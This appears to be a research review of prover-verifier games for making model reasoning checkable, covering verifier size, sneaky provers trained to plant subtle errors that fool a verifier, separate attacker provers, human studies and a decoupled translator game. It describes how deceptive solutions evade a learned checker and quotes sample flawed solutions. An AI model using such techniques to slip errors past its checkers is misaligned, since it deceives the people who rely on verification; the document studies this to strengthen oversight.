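R_V = −½ E[l(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] − ½ E[l(v(x, s(x)), c(x, s(x)))],

where E is an average over problems and l is a loss that equals zero only when the score matches the truth. The provers' reward, R_P, averages over the two roles and follows two rules. A solution that fits its role, meaning correct for the helpful prover and incorrect for the sneaky one, always earns more than a solution that doesn't. Among solutions that fit, a higher score from the verifier earns more.

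A verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium is a set of strategies (v\*, h\*, s\*) that meets two conditions:

- Given v\*, no other pair of provers would earn a higher R_P than h\* and s\*.
- No other verifier would earn a higher R_V than v\*, taking into account that the provers would give their best response to it.

Theorem 1 is that such an equilibrium exists exactly when completeness and soundness hold for v\* and h\*, provided each prover can be any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions.

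To prove one direction, suppose the two properties hold. The helpful prover is always right and always accepted, so it can't do better. The sneaky prover's wrong solutions all score zero, and switching to correct ones would lower its reward. The verifier's loss is already zero, so it can't improve either.

For the other direction, suppose the players are in equilibrium and the verifier's loss is zero. If the helpful prover got some problem wrong, it could increase its reward by switching to a correct solution. If the verifier gave one of the helpful prover's correct solutions less than the maximum score, its loss would be above zero. And if some wrong solution scored above zero, the sneaky prover would switch to it. Each case contradicts the assumption, so completeness and soundness must hold.

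This proof sets no minimum on the ability of a real verifier, because it assumes that the verifier's loss can reach zero. It also assumes a very able prover, since it replaces any wrong answer with a correct one that a real prover might not be able to find. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proves a similar theorem for its own version of the game and gives a perfect classifier as the verifier with zero loss, but anyone who had a perfect classifier would not need to train a verifier. Anil and colleagues state a comparable assumption in their definition of the problem, which is that the set of verifiers under consideration includes one that is complete and sound.

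Suppose this assumption fails because the verifier can check arithmetic but can't tell whether the equations match the words of the problem. On the problem about Shawna's father, the helpful prover writes 3 × 3 = 9 and 5 × 9 = 45. The sneaky prover writes 3 × 5 = 15 and 5 × 15 = 75. The verifier can't distinguish the two solutions, and each appears half the time, so its best option is to score both 0.5. No player can gain by changing strategy, yet the verifier is neither complete nor sound, and retraining it on more solutions like the sneaky prover's would not help.

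The theorem also permits a verifier that is too strong to be useful. A verifier that can work out that the father is 45 could accept any solution ending in 45 and reject all others. It would be complete and sound, but the prover could write nonsense above the answer and still earn full reward. Completeness and soundness produce readable solutions only if the verifier needs the reasoning to judge the answer. Kirchner and colleagues do assume that their verifier could not produce a solution without the prover's help, however much data it had.

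For some problems, it is easy to find a verifier between these two extremes. Anil and colleagues give the example of subset sum, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. A list of 40 numbers has about a trillion subsets, so finding the right one may take a very long search, but checking a proposed subset takes only addition. A verifier could therefore be far weaker than the prover and still check its answers. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a suitable limit is harder on toy problems. It may also be hard on grade-school maths, where checking a solution takes almost the same steps as writing one.

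### Verifiers from a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute to equal size

Kirchner and colleagues tested how the verifier's size affects training by varying it while keeping the prover the same. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the researchers had already lightly trained them on mathematical writing. The problems came from GSM, a collection of grade-school word problems, plus 100,000 problems generated by ChatGPT. The researchers trained the provers on half the problems and the verifiers on the other half.

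At each size, the verifier and the prover trained in the usual alternating rounds. The prover received a reward of −1 for each solution that scored below the average for its batch. For a solution that scored above average, the reward was the amount by which it exceeded the average if it fitted its role, and the negative of that amount if it didn't.

The table shows how training went at each verifier size, measured by pretraining compute.

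| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 (10⁻⁴) | Unstable training; weak provers whose solutions are hard to read |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/63 (10⁻³ to 10⁻¹·⁸) | Much the same pattern at every size tested |
| Equal (10⁰) | Accurate provers whose solutions are hard to read; the verifier does not become more robust over the rounds |

In the middle range, training follows the pattern the method is meant to produce. Both provers become steadily more convincing within a round. In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover eventually writes incorrect solutions that score as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones, but this takes more training steps as the rounds go on. The helpful prover becomes more accurate for most of a round, then less accurate near the end, possibly because it shares its weights with the sneaky prover.

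With the smallest verifier, the solutions stopped making sense. One published sample, answering the problem about Shawna's father, opens with a long string of sentences introducing "useful concepts" and "useful notations" but defines none of them. It then treats the ages as amounts of money, calculates 3 × 5 as 190, adds 300 and 190 to get 385, and concludes that "he paid a total of 385 dollars".

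This sample shows the kind of writing that training against a very weak verifier can produce, but it is limited evidence about how small the verifier can be. It comes from the first round, before the verifier had seen any adversarial solutions, and it does not show whether the prover was in its helpful or sneaky role. Incorrect solutions from early rounds with the 1/1,000 verifier also contained obvious mistakes and irrelevant remarks, but solutions improved in later rounds with that verifier, unlike with the smallest one. The instability of training with the smallest verifier and the weakness of the provers it produced are therefore stronger evidence for a lower limit on verifier size.

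### Rewarding the prover only for being convincing

Kirchner and colleagues also varied the verifier's size in a version of the game without roles. The prover's reward was the verifier's score, whether the solution was right or wrong. This breaks the theorem's first rule, because a wrong solution can earn as much as a correct one. DeepMind's baseline without a critic used the same reward but did not retrain the verifier between rounds.

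Each round continued until the prover was exploiting the verifier so much that fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct. The researchers then sampled solutions from every saved stage of the prover's training, balanced them so that half were correct, and added them to the verifier's training data.

The verifiers ranged from 1/10,000 of the prover's compute to equal to it. At almost every size, the prover's accuracy took longer to collapse in later rounds, although the 1/1,000 verifier got somewhat worse at times. Larger verifiers also allowed the prover to reach a higher peak accuracy before the collapse. Up to 1/100, larger verifiers needed fewer rounds before the prover could no longer break them within 8,000 training steps. Verifiers between about 1/333 and 1/100 gained the most from repeated rounds, while those at 1/1,000 or below and the one equal to the prover gained less.

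This supports a middle range, but a slightly different one. The 1/1,000 verifier worked well in the main method but relatively poorly here, so the best verifier size seems to depend on how the prover is rewarded as well as on the gap between the two models.

The results also measure only how hard the verifier is to fool, and a verifier that is harder to fool doesn't necessarily lead to solutions that are easier to read. When the team later attacked these verifiers with provers trained on other rewards, the verifiers had become more robust in some cases but not others. In a pilot study, ten people judged solutions from three rounds of training in which the verifier was about 1/1,000 the size of the prover, and their accuracy did not change significantly between rounds. The pilot can't rule out an effect, because it had design flaws such as showing participants the earlier rounds first.

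### Why the extremes might fail

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be fundamentally unable to verify solutions. The arithmetic-only verifier above has this problem, because more training data can't help it detect a difference that it can't represent. But the sweep without roles complicates this explanation. Even the smallest verifier there generally became harder to exploit over the rounds, so it must have learned something from its training data. Perhaps it learned to reject the particular tricks it had seen, such as pages of empty definitions, without learning to follow the reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues' explanation would be convincing if the smallest verifier did little better than chance at classifying ordinary solutions, written before anyone had trained a prover to fool it.

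They suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier its own size because the two models are very similar. A solution that seems right to the prover would then also seem right to the verifier, and retraining would have trouble making their judgments differ. This could explain why the verifier did not become more robust, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of similarity from that of size. A verifier as large as the prover but from another model family, trained on different text, would presumably make different mistakes. If it became more robust over the rounds, similarity would be the likely cause of the original failure.

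The solutions may have been hard to read because the verifier could solve many of the problems itself. This is a simpler explanation than similarity, which does not obviously explain the result. The prover started with fairly high accuracy on GSM, so a verifier of the same size from the same family could probably work out many answers and compare them with the prover's. It would then act much like an answer key, and provers trained directly on an answer key also become accurate but write solutions that are hard to read. One test would be to show the verifier only the final answers. If its scores barely changed, it was not relying on the reasoning.

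If these explanations are right, a verifier is too weak when it can't follow solutions to the task, and too strong when it can solve the task without them or makes the same mistakes as the prover. A single ratio of verifier to prover compute would therefore be a poor guide across tasks. With the same prover, a verifier with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute might be suitable for grade-school maths but far too weak for research mathematics.

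The experiment can't confirm this because the prover's size never changed. Shrinking the verifier widened its gap with the prover but also made it worse at grade-school maths. Training the 1/10,000 verifier with a smaller prover would separate these effects. If training still failed, the cause would be the verifier's own weakness, whereas success would mean that the gap itself matters.

### How far the range can be trusted

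Kirchner and colleagues say they can't rule out poor settings as the cause of the failures at both extremes. They mainly adjusted the share of the verifier's training data that came from each earlier round. They chose this mixture for the 1/1,000 verifier and used it at every other size, but a much smaller or larger verifier might have needed a different one. Tuning can't explain all the results, because they also tuned the mixture at 1/1,000 in the sweep without roles, and somewhat larger verifiers still benefited more.

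The upper limit on the verifier's strength is especially uncertain. The main method has no reported results between 1/63 of the prover's compute and equality, so training might stop working at 1/50, or might work until the two models are almost the same size. It also has none between 1/10,000 and 1/1,000, so the lower limit could be anywhere in that range.

The similarity within the middle range is also in the training curves, mainly in how the two provers' accuracy changed during each round. The main study of human readers used solutions only from the run with the 1/1,000 verifier. People also judged solutions from the run with equal-sized models, but the researchers call that evaluation potentially flawed. It is therefore unknown whether solutions written for a 1/63 verifier are as legible as those written for a 1/1,000 verifier. Larger verifiers in this range were harder for separately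 trained sneaky provers to exploit, which is a reason to prefer them if the solutions written for them are equally legible.

All of these results come from one relatively easy dataset with fairly standard solutions. Kirchner and colleagues also trained the starting prover on some of GSM's training problems, though they saw a similar pattern with models that had no special mathematical training. Harder problems could shift both limits, because a very small verifier would be more likely to lose track of a long argument and a verifier as large as the prover would be less likely to solve the problem without help.

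The range appears to rest on this one 2024 paper, since no later study seems to have repeated the comparison of sizes. OpenAI did not disclose the exact sizes of its models, so other researchers can't reproduce the pairings. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* includes a small reproduction of the original method with open models, using Llama-2-7b-chat as the prover and Qwen2-1.5B, which has about a fifth as many parameters, as the verifier. That gap in parameters is much narrower than the one in OpenAI's middle range, although the models come from different families and parameters are not the same as compute.

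As in OpenAI's experiments, the helpful prover's accuracy began to fall partway through each round. By the fourth round, the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores, even after eight passes through the training data, and the researchers stopped. This suggests that a verifier can become more robust even when it is not much smaller than the prover. But the sneaky prover may have failed because it started from a weak model, which solved only 9.6% of the test problems. The reproduction also changed the method in several ways, including giving the sneaky prover the correct answer. Nobody tested whether people found the solutions easier to check.

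The same researchers tried a smaller verifier, Qwen2-0.5B, in a preliminary run of their own version of the game and saw only limited improvements in legibility. This is consistent with a minimum verifier size, but they compared the solutions by impression and published no measurements.

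## How strong must the sneaky prover be?

A verifier learns only from the solutions in its training set. The helpful prover is trained to be correct, so its mistakes are accidental, while the sneaky prover is trained to produce errors that the verifier misses. If the sneaky prover never produces a certain kind of error, the verifier may still accept that error after training.

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) analyses a game that shows what goes wrong without a capable adversary. A prover selects part of a picture, and the verifier has to name the subject. Suppose the subjects are boats and islands, and sea and sky appear equally often with both. The helpful prover and the verifier could settle on a code in which a patch of sea means a boat and a patch of sky means an island. The verifier would always be right, although the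 patches themselves carry no information about the subject. An adversary can break the code by sending a patch of sky from a picture of a boat. The verifier then learns to answer "don't know" to both patches, and the helpful prover has to send something that only boats or only islands have. If the adversary were too weak to find the patch of sky, the code would survive, and the verifier would look both complete and sound.

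### Which provers does soundness cover?

Kirchner and colleagues limit soundness to the helpful prover's model family because they want to know whether one system can trust another of a certain size, architecture and training method. In practice they test robustness only to a narrower set of attacks that stay fairly close to the helpful prover's solutions, since the main worry is a small error that invalidates the conclusion.

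This assurance no longer holds if a developer keeps the verifier but replaces the prover with a stronger model, which may make errors that no model in the original family could. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 verifiers with 15 models that generated answers. Stronger generators made fewer surface-level errors, such as self-contradictions, and verifiers were worse at catching their wrong answers. Those wrong answers were accidental, and a strong model trained to deceive would presumably be even harder to catch. The developer would need to retrain the verifier against a sneaky prover as strong as the new model.

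The assurance can also fail when the prover stays the same. Soundness covers every incorrect solution the family could produce, but training reveals only the ones the sneaky prover finds. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior the model already shows occasionally, so a trick that appears once in a million attempts may never be rewarded.

Some checks have a guaranteed chance of catching a false claim, whatever strategy the prover uses. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of an organizer deciding whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. Because the organizer checks one of the schedule's J requirements at random, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/J, however clever its author. Developers usually judge a learned verifier by its average performance, which can hide systematic failures that a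 prover could exploit. Zhang and colleagues would therefore accept a model as the checker only if, for every prover strategy, there is a limit on how often it passes a false claim.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* defines soundness over all possible solutions, so the goal doesn't depend on the adversary. But the verifier still trains on the errors that one sneaky model finds.

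### Can the sneaky prover be weaker than the helpful one?

A perfect adversary is feasible only for small problems. Wäldchen and colleagues mention census records with 14 entries. There are 3,432 ways to choose seven entries to show, few enough for the prover to try them all. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which builds on their framework, notes that such a search is not feasible for high-dimensional data such as images.

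Wäldchen and colleagues prove that a weaker adversary can be enough, as long as it finds the helpful prover's features at a comparable rate. They measure this with the relative success rate, α. For each class, they consider the inputs that contain a feature the helpful prover has used to convince the verifier of that class. They divide how often the adversary convinces the verifier of that class when that class is wrong by how often the helpful prover does so when it is right. With two classes, α is the lower of the two ratios.

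The theorem concerns precision, which is how reliably the helpful prover's chosen features indicate the true class:

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB)).

ε_c bounds how often the verifier fails with the helpful prover's features, and ε_s bounds how often the adversary fools the verifier. B is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller. The factor κ is large when a set of features is concentrated in a few examples of one class but spread over many examples of the other.

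Suppose both error rates are 5%, the classes are equal in size, and κ is 1.

| Relative success rate α | Guaranteed precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 61% |
| 0.01 | 11% |

A feature unrelated to the class already has a precision of 50%, so the guarantee in the last row is worthless. The adversary fools the verifier 5% of the time in every row, so a developer can learn little from a measured error rate without some idea of how strong the adversary was.

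Wäldchen and colleagues expect α to be reasonably large if the adversary's algorithm is at least as powerful as the helpful prover's. For example, an auditor testing a company's hiring system would need an adversary with as much computing power as the company's prover. The theorem doesn't carry over directly to mathematical solutions, because a prover in this game can only select parts of a real input, while a sneaky prover writing a solution can include false statements. But it supports making the sneaky prover about as capable as the helpful one.

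### One model in two roles

Kirchner and colleagues keep the two roles evenly matched by using one model with two prompts. For the sneaky role, they tell the model to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and warn that it will get negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious. Because the roles share weights, they have the same size and starting knowledge, and anything the model learns about mathematics in one role is available in the other.

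In the main run, each round stops when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as highly, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones. The next verifier therefore trains on errors that fooled the last one. The sneaky prover gets more training in later rounds because a more robust verifier takes longer to fool. Some runs instead used a fixed 4,000 or 8,000 steps per round, and the team saw no qualitative difference.

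If the sneaky prover never reaches the helpful prover's scores, the stopping rule cannot show whether the verifier is robust or the sneaky prover is weak. This happened in the last round of the small reproduction with open models.

Published samples from OpenAI's experiment show the sneaky prover improving. A solution from the first round makes three errors. It adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. A solution from a later round, which calculates the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400, makes only one error. It divides 1,150 by 400 to get 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it buys four gallons instead of three. When GPT-4 rated small portions of the sneaky solutions, the average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest stayed very low, which suggests that the flaws had become confined to fewer places.

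Sharing weights may also explain why the helpful prover's accuracy falls late in each round, because training the model to be wrong as the sneaky prover could make it less accurate as the helpful one. Kirchner and colleagues evaluate the last helpful prover from each round, so their results include any such drop. Separate models would avoid this interference, but they could come to differ in strength or style.

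### When the verifier learns style instead of correctness

After the first round, the verifier's training set contains solutions from both provers. Most of the helpful prover's solutions are correct and most of the sneaky prover's are incorrect, so any feature that reveals which prover wrote a solution also predicts whether it is correct. Suppose the helpful prover always starts by restating the question and the sneaky prover never does. The verifier can then do well on its training set by checking for the restatement and ignoring the mathematics. In the next round, the sneaky prover can fool the verifier just by restating the question.

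Kirchner and colleagues found that the prover's reward rule affects how far the two styles separate. Let V be the verifier's score for a solution, and V′ that score minus the average for solutions to the same problem in the same role. Let a be 1 if the solution fits its role and −1 if it does not. The first rule below is the one from the main experiments:

- **Signed relative convincingness (SRC):** the reward is a × V′ if V′ > 0, and −1 otherwise.
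- **Correctness-gated convincingness (CGC):** the reward is V if a = 1, and −2 otherwise.

The table applies both rules to four invented solutions by the sneaky prover, whose average score is 0.3.

| Solution | V | V′ | SRC reward | CGC reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, convincing | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Right, convincing | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −2 |
| Right, unconvincing | −0.3 | −0.6 | −1 | −2 |
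| Wrong, unconvincing | −1.0 | −1.3 | −1 | −1 |

Under CGC, the crude error in the last row earns the sneaky prover more than either correct solution, so the prover gains by being wrong even if the verifier catches the error. Under SRC, a crude error earns no more than an unconvincing correct solution and less than a convincing correct one. This gives the prover more reason to keep its writing close to what the verifier accepts.

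The training runs fit this account. With CGC, the sneaky prover's accuracy dropped quickly, while its solutions became convincing more slowly than with SRC. CGC satisfies the assumptions of the equilibrium theorem. SRC trained better even though it violates them for solutions with below-average scores.

The team measured how different the two styles were by training a very small model, called a discriminator, to tell which prover had written a solution. They trained a new discriminator for every 400 steps of prover training. They scored it by ROC AUC, the probability that it ranks a random solution from one prover above a random solution from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

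| Reward rule | Early rounds | Late rounds |
|---|---|---|
| SRC | Provers soon become separable; close to 1 by the end of the first round | Hard to separate; about 0.5 throughout the last round |
| CGC | Highly separable | Still highly separable |

The verifier's progress followed the same pattern. With SRC, the sneaky prover needed more steps to succeed as the rounds went on. With CGC, that number fell from the second round to the fourth and rose again only from the sixth. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that solutions written after the provers have separated do little to make the verifier more robust. If so, stopping each round early also keeps the less useful examples out of the next training set.

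These results do not prove that style caused the trouble. The team tuned the training data mixture for SRC and reused it for CGC, and CGC might also have needed more rounds. The sneaky prover also took longer to become mostly wrong in later SRC rounds, so some of the similarity may be because solutions from both roles were still correct. A cleaner test would have a third model rewrite every solution in one style before the verifier sees it. If CGC then worked as well as SRC, style would be the likely cause.

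In samples from the decoupled variant, the honest and sneaky provers are hard to tell apart by style. In one problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds, both provers state that yesterday's number was 42 and calculate 3 × 42 = 126 for today. The honest prover then answers 168, and the sneaky one answers 126. The verifier can tell which is right only by noticing that the two days' numbers must be added, a step neither solution shows.

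Other adversarial methods may have the same problem. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a generator to insert errors into correct reasoning steps and a verifier of the same size to detect them. The verifier sees equal shares of reference steps from a dataset and steps altered by the generator. Some of the altered steps come from earlier versions of the generator, so that the verifier does not forget old errors. A verifier trained this way could partly learn to tell the generator's writing from the dataset's, but this one must have learned more than that, because it helped other models solve unfamiliar problems.

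### Attacks from separate provers

When a sneaky prover needs more steps in the main run, sharing weights with the helpful prover might be holding it back, rather than a better verifier. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained sneaky-only provers with separate weights against verifiers from five rounds. They trained one with the SRC reward, one with the CGC reward, and one with a reward only for being convincing.

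The SRC and CGC attackers succeeded if 95% of their solutions were incorrect and these scored as highly, on average, as the helpful prover's correct solutions from the same round. The third attacker succeeded if its accuracy fell below 20%.

Attackers generally needed more steps against verifiers from later rounds. After the first round (round 0), no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with 1/100 of the prover's compute. The SRC attacker and the attacker rewarded only for its score could still exploit a verifier with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute until round 4.

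The later verifiers were therefore robust to more than the adversary they had been trained against. They also got better at catching ordinary mistakes. Given equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the same round's helpful prover, later verifiers more often ranked a correct solution highest.

But an attack that fails after 8,000 steps may only have searched badly or stopped too soon. Kirchner and colleagues call their tests far from complete and say there is no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover in the family. They did not try attacks that use the verifier's weights or existing methods for getting around language models' safeguards. Their criteria would also count an attacker as unsuccessful if it reliably fooled the verifier on one problem in ten but failed on the rest. None of the reported attacks used a more capable model than the original prover, so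 they don't test the verifier against the stronger provers that the definition of soundness leaves out.

### Too weak, too strong or merely different

The most direct test of a weak adversary's effect is *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a sneaky generator to turn correct steps in mathematical solutions into incorrect ones, and a critic to catch them. An altered step counted as an error only if another model could usually finish the problem from the original step but never from the altered one. Although both players started as the same model with 7 billion parameters, the sneaky generator was weaker from the beginning.

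One round of the game raised the critic's average score on a benchmark of human-checked steps from 70.8% to 76.8%. The updated generator then fooled the updated critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on those games lowered the critic's score to 72.0%. The updated generator fooled the original critic 32.5% of the time, and adding those games to the training data produced a critic that scored 77.7%.

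Chen and colleagues compare this to learning chess, where people improve most against opponents of similar skill. Their result is good evidence that training unevenly matched players can undo earlier progress, though they suspect overfitting contributed. It is weaker evidence about the sneaky generator's own strength, because they made the match more even by bringing back an older critic, not by improving the generator. The gain over the first round was also less than one percentage point.

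A sneaky prover is too strong for the verifier when it writes errors that the verifier could not learn to recognise, however many examples it saw. The verifier would then have to doubt the helpful prover's correct solutions too, much as a dominant critic in debate can lead a judge to reject good answers. This may be why training failed with OpenAI's smallest verifier, although the mismatch there came from a weaker verifier rather than a stronger prover.

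Wäldchen and colleagues gave their adversary an advantage in one experiment on handwritten digits. It could search each test image for the most misleading pixels, while the helpful prover could use only what it had learned from the training images. The guarantee remained valid but was well below the precision they measured. The game has no written arguments, so the experiment shows only that a stronger adversary can make a verifier look worse than it is.

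The comparison of SRC and CGC comes closest to testing a sneaky prover that differs only in style, but the two rules also change the prover's incentives. No experiment here varies the sneaky prover's strength while holding the verifier and the helpful prover fixed. Such an experiment would need sneaky provers of several sizes, all writing in the helpful prover's style, and a common set of attacks at the end to compare the verifiers trained against them.

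## Does a solution written for a small verifier help a person, and what does it cost?

A robust verifier is useful only if people can check the solutions it accepts. The small verifier stands in for human readers during training, so the OpenAI team also measured how well people judged solutions from different stages of training.

### The main human study

Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution to a GSM test problem was correct. The solutions came from the prover before training, from the helpful prover at the end of each round, and from a prover trained only for correct final answers, after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. They had no calculator or scratch paper, worked for at most four hours, and never learned whether their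 judgements were right. The team collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four contractors whose results were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

| Source of the solutions | Prover's accuracy | How people did |
|---|---|---|
| Prover before training | Lowest | Reliably told correct from incorrect |
| Trained only for correctness | Highest | Noticeably less accurate and slower |
| Helpful prover, successive rounds | In between, and rising | More accurate and faster with each stage of training |
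| Helpful prover, final round | In between | About as accurate as before training |

The paper plots people's accuracy but gives no figures. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. The prover trained only for correctness began to solve each problem in several ways, which made its solutions longer. Later in training, its solutions became largely unintelligible, although the final answers were still right. People's accuracy fell most on the problems that this prover could not reliably solve, where a reader most needs to notice mistakes.

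The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge from round to round, but by the end they were only as easy to judge as the untrained prover's. The early rounds must therefore have made them harder to judge, and the later rounds reversed this. The study shows that a prover can become more accurate without its solutions ending up harder to check than they were before training.

The time limit makes the comparison with correctness-only training harder to interpret. Contractors who ran out of time were told to guess from what they had read, so a clear but long solution could do as badly as a confusing one. Cutting the correctness-only solutions to a single method and testing them again would show how much of their poor result came from length.

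### The pilot with sneaky solutions

The main study did not include the sneaky prover, so its incorrect solutions were ordinary mistakes. The evidence on deliberate deception comes from the same ten-person pilot that tested the game without roles. The contractors, who had one minute per solution, correctly labelled a comparatively high share of the sneaky prover's solutions, but that share fell over the rounds.

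Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. Because it ran through the rounds in order over about a month, tiredness could have produced the fall, or practice could have hidden a larger one. In their abstract, they nevertheless present the fall next to the main study's results, as though the evidence for both were equally good. The evidence on soundness against an adversary when the verifier is a person comes from this pilot, which had ten contractors.

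If the fall is real, the contractors, who had no such training, became easier to fool while the retrained verifier became harder to fool. A person reading the work of a possibly deceptive model might then do better with the trained verifier's score and the text than with the text alone.

### Why legibility might not carry over to people

Completeness and soundness are properties of one particular verifier, and the equilibrium theorem does not cover any other reader. If a prover wrote each step in a dense shorthand that its verifier had learned to check perfectly, both properties would hold even though no person could read the solution. The evidence that people benefited comes from experiments, and Kirchner and colleagues say the result surprised them.

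Solutions written for the small verifier may have stayed readable to people because the prover and verifier both learned from human writing, including human-written mathematics shortly before the game began. A small penalty also kept the prover close to its original style. But the prover trained only for correctness had the same start and the same penalty, and its solutions still became unreadable. So the verifier probably helped keep the solutions readable, perhaps because a small model trained on human text also follows ordinary human steps most easily.

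This overlap could disappear if the verifier and the reader make different mistakes. If the verifier never loses track of a variable, training does not reward the prover for reminding the reader what the variable stands for. Shared mistakes cause a different problem. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well people and six models that process images and text could detect planted errors in reasoning about an image. Both had the most trouble detecting omitted steps. If the verifier has this weakness, training would not reward the prover for including the missing step, and a person would be unlikely to notice its absence.

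Harder problems pose another risk, because few readers could check a graduate-level chemistry solution by redoing it, as they could a grade-school sum. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, studied harder problems with weak models as the readers. They collected solutions to competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and law-school logic puzzles from 12 open reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They then gave two much smaller models increasingly long opening sections of a correct solution and had them try to finish the problem.

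More accurate models tended to be slightly less useful to the small models (correlation −0.39). The most accurate, gpt-oss-120B, ranked second to last in usefulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy, ranked first and third in usefulness, so the abstract overstates the result when it says the highest-performing models rank lowest. The rankings were similar for both small models, with an average correlation of 0.90, so working that is legible to one small model seems to be legible to another. However, the small models were continuing another model's working, which is a different task from checking it, and no people took part.

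Readers with more than 45 seconds might also see less difference between the provers, since they could work through a badly written solution line by line. How easily a person can check a solution also depends partly on its layout, which a verifier reading plain text isn't trained to reward. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had 125 people check explanations of grade-school problems. Each person saw ten explanations in one of four formats. With ordinary text, people detected 73.5% of the errors and took about 65 seconds per problem. With the same steps drawn as an interactive diagram, they detected 85.6% and took about 58 seconds. Nine tenths of the explanations in the pool contained a planted error, so these rates are not comparable with those from OpenAI's balanced study.

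### The legibility tax

The helpful prover stays readable but solves fewer problems than a prover trained only for correctness, a loss called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, puts the accuracy of OpenAI's helpful prover at 60% and that of its correctness-only prover at 80%, a tax of 20 percentage points. OpenAI reports that its method kept half of the improvement from correctness-only training.

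Much of the loss in accuracy probably arises because the model uses the same text to solve the problem and to explain the solution. It works out its answer as it writes, and the verifier scores everything it writes. Solving a problem twice and comparing the answers can catch a mistake, but it gives the reader twice as much to check. The reward also contributes to the loss. A correct solution that scores below average gets the same penalty as an incorrect one, so the helpful prover can lose reward for a sound method that the small verifier can't follow. Sharing weights with the sneaky prover may further reduce the helpful prover's accuracy at the end of each round.

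Kirchner and colleagues thought their estimate of the tax might be "overly pessimistic", because one model could reason however it liked and a second could turn the result into a justification for people. They also wanted this separation because training a model's reasoning to satisfy a verifier might teach the model to hide its intentions. They noted that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but more legible. A fair measure of the tax would compare provers whose solutions people can check equally well, but the team knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point. The tax could also be larger on harder problems, since a model may need more false starts to find an answer.

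A study of DeepSeek-R1 gives some support for separating the two texts. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, had 100 people rate reasoning about when events took place. Each person saw one kind of text. People rated their understanding of R1's raw working at 3.46 out of 5 and of its summaries at 4.55. They also found the raw working much more mentally demanding. Yet when the researchers trained four small models on the different texts, three learned best from the raw working. Text that helps a model reach an answer may therefore be a poor choice to show a reader. However, the ratings measure how easy a text felt, and a smooth summary of a wrong answer might feel just as easy.

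### The decoupled game

Kim and Lee tried the separation that Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. Their game has three parts:

- **Solver:** It trains first, with reward only for correct final answers, and then stays fixed.
- **Translator:** It reads the problem and the solver's working, and rewrites the working for the verifier. One model plays two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's final answer. The sneaky translator sees the true answer and must end with a different one.
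- **Verifier:** It learns to score translations with correct final answers above those with incorrect ones.

Let s be the solver's output on problem x, y the true answer, τ the faithful translator and τ′ the sneaky one. As before, v is the verifier's score and c is 1 for a correct final answer. A new function, f, is 1 if the translation ends with the solver's answer. The translators' combined reward is

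R_T = ½ E[r(v(x, τ(s)), f(s, τ(s)))] + ½ E[r(v(x, τ′(s, y)), 1 − c(x, τ′(s, y)))],

where r follows the same two rules as the provers' reward in the original game. Compared with the original game, the helpful side's correctness has given way to agreement with the solver. Completeness changes to match: the verifier must accept the faithful translation whenever the solver is right, but the solver need not always be right. Kim and Lee prove that the game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound. If the solver is wrong, the faithful translator also has to argue for a wrong answer, and a sound verifier rejects it.

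The solver and translator both started from Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier started from Qwen2-1.5B. Kim and Lee used 16,000 problems from GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged set of grade-school math problems. Half were for the solver and translator, and half were for the verifier. They sampled 16 solutions per problem from the solver and ran eight rounds. They trained each new verifier on translations from all rounds so far, weighting each round twice as heavily as the one before.

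| System | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Reproduction of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of test problems, so almost no accuracy was lost. The design nearly guarantees this, because the translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. A translator that copied the solver's working unchanged would have lost no accuracy.

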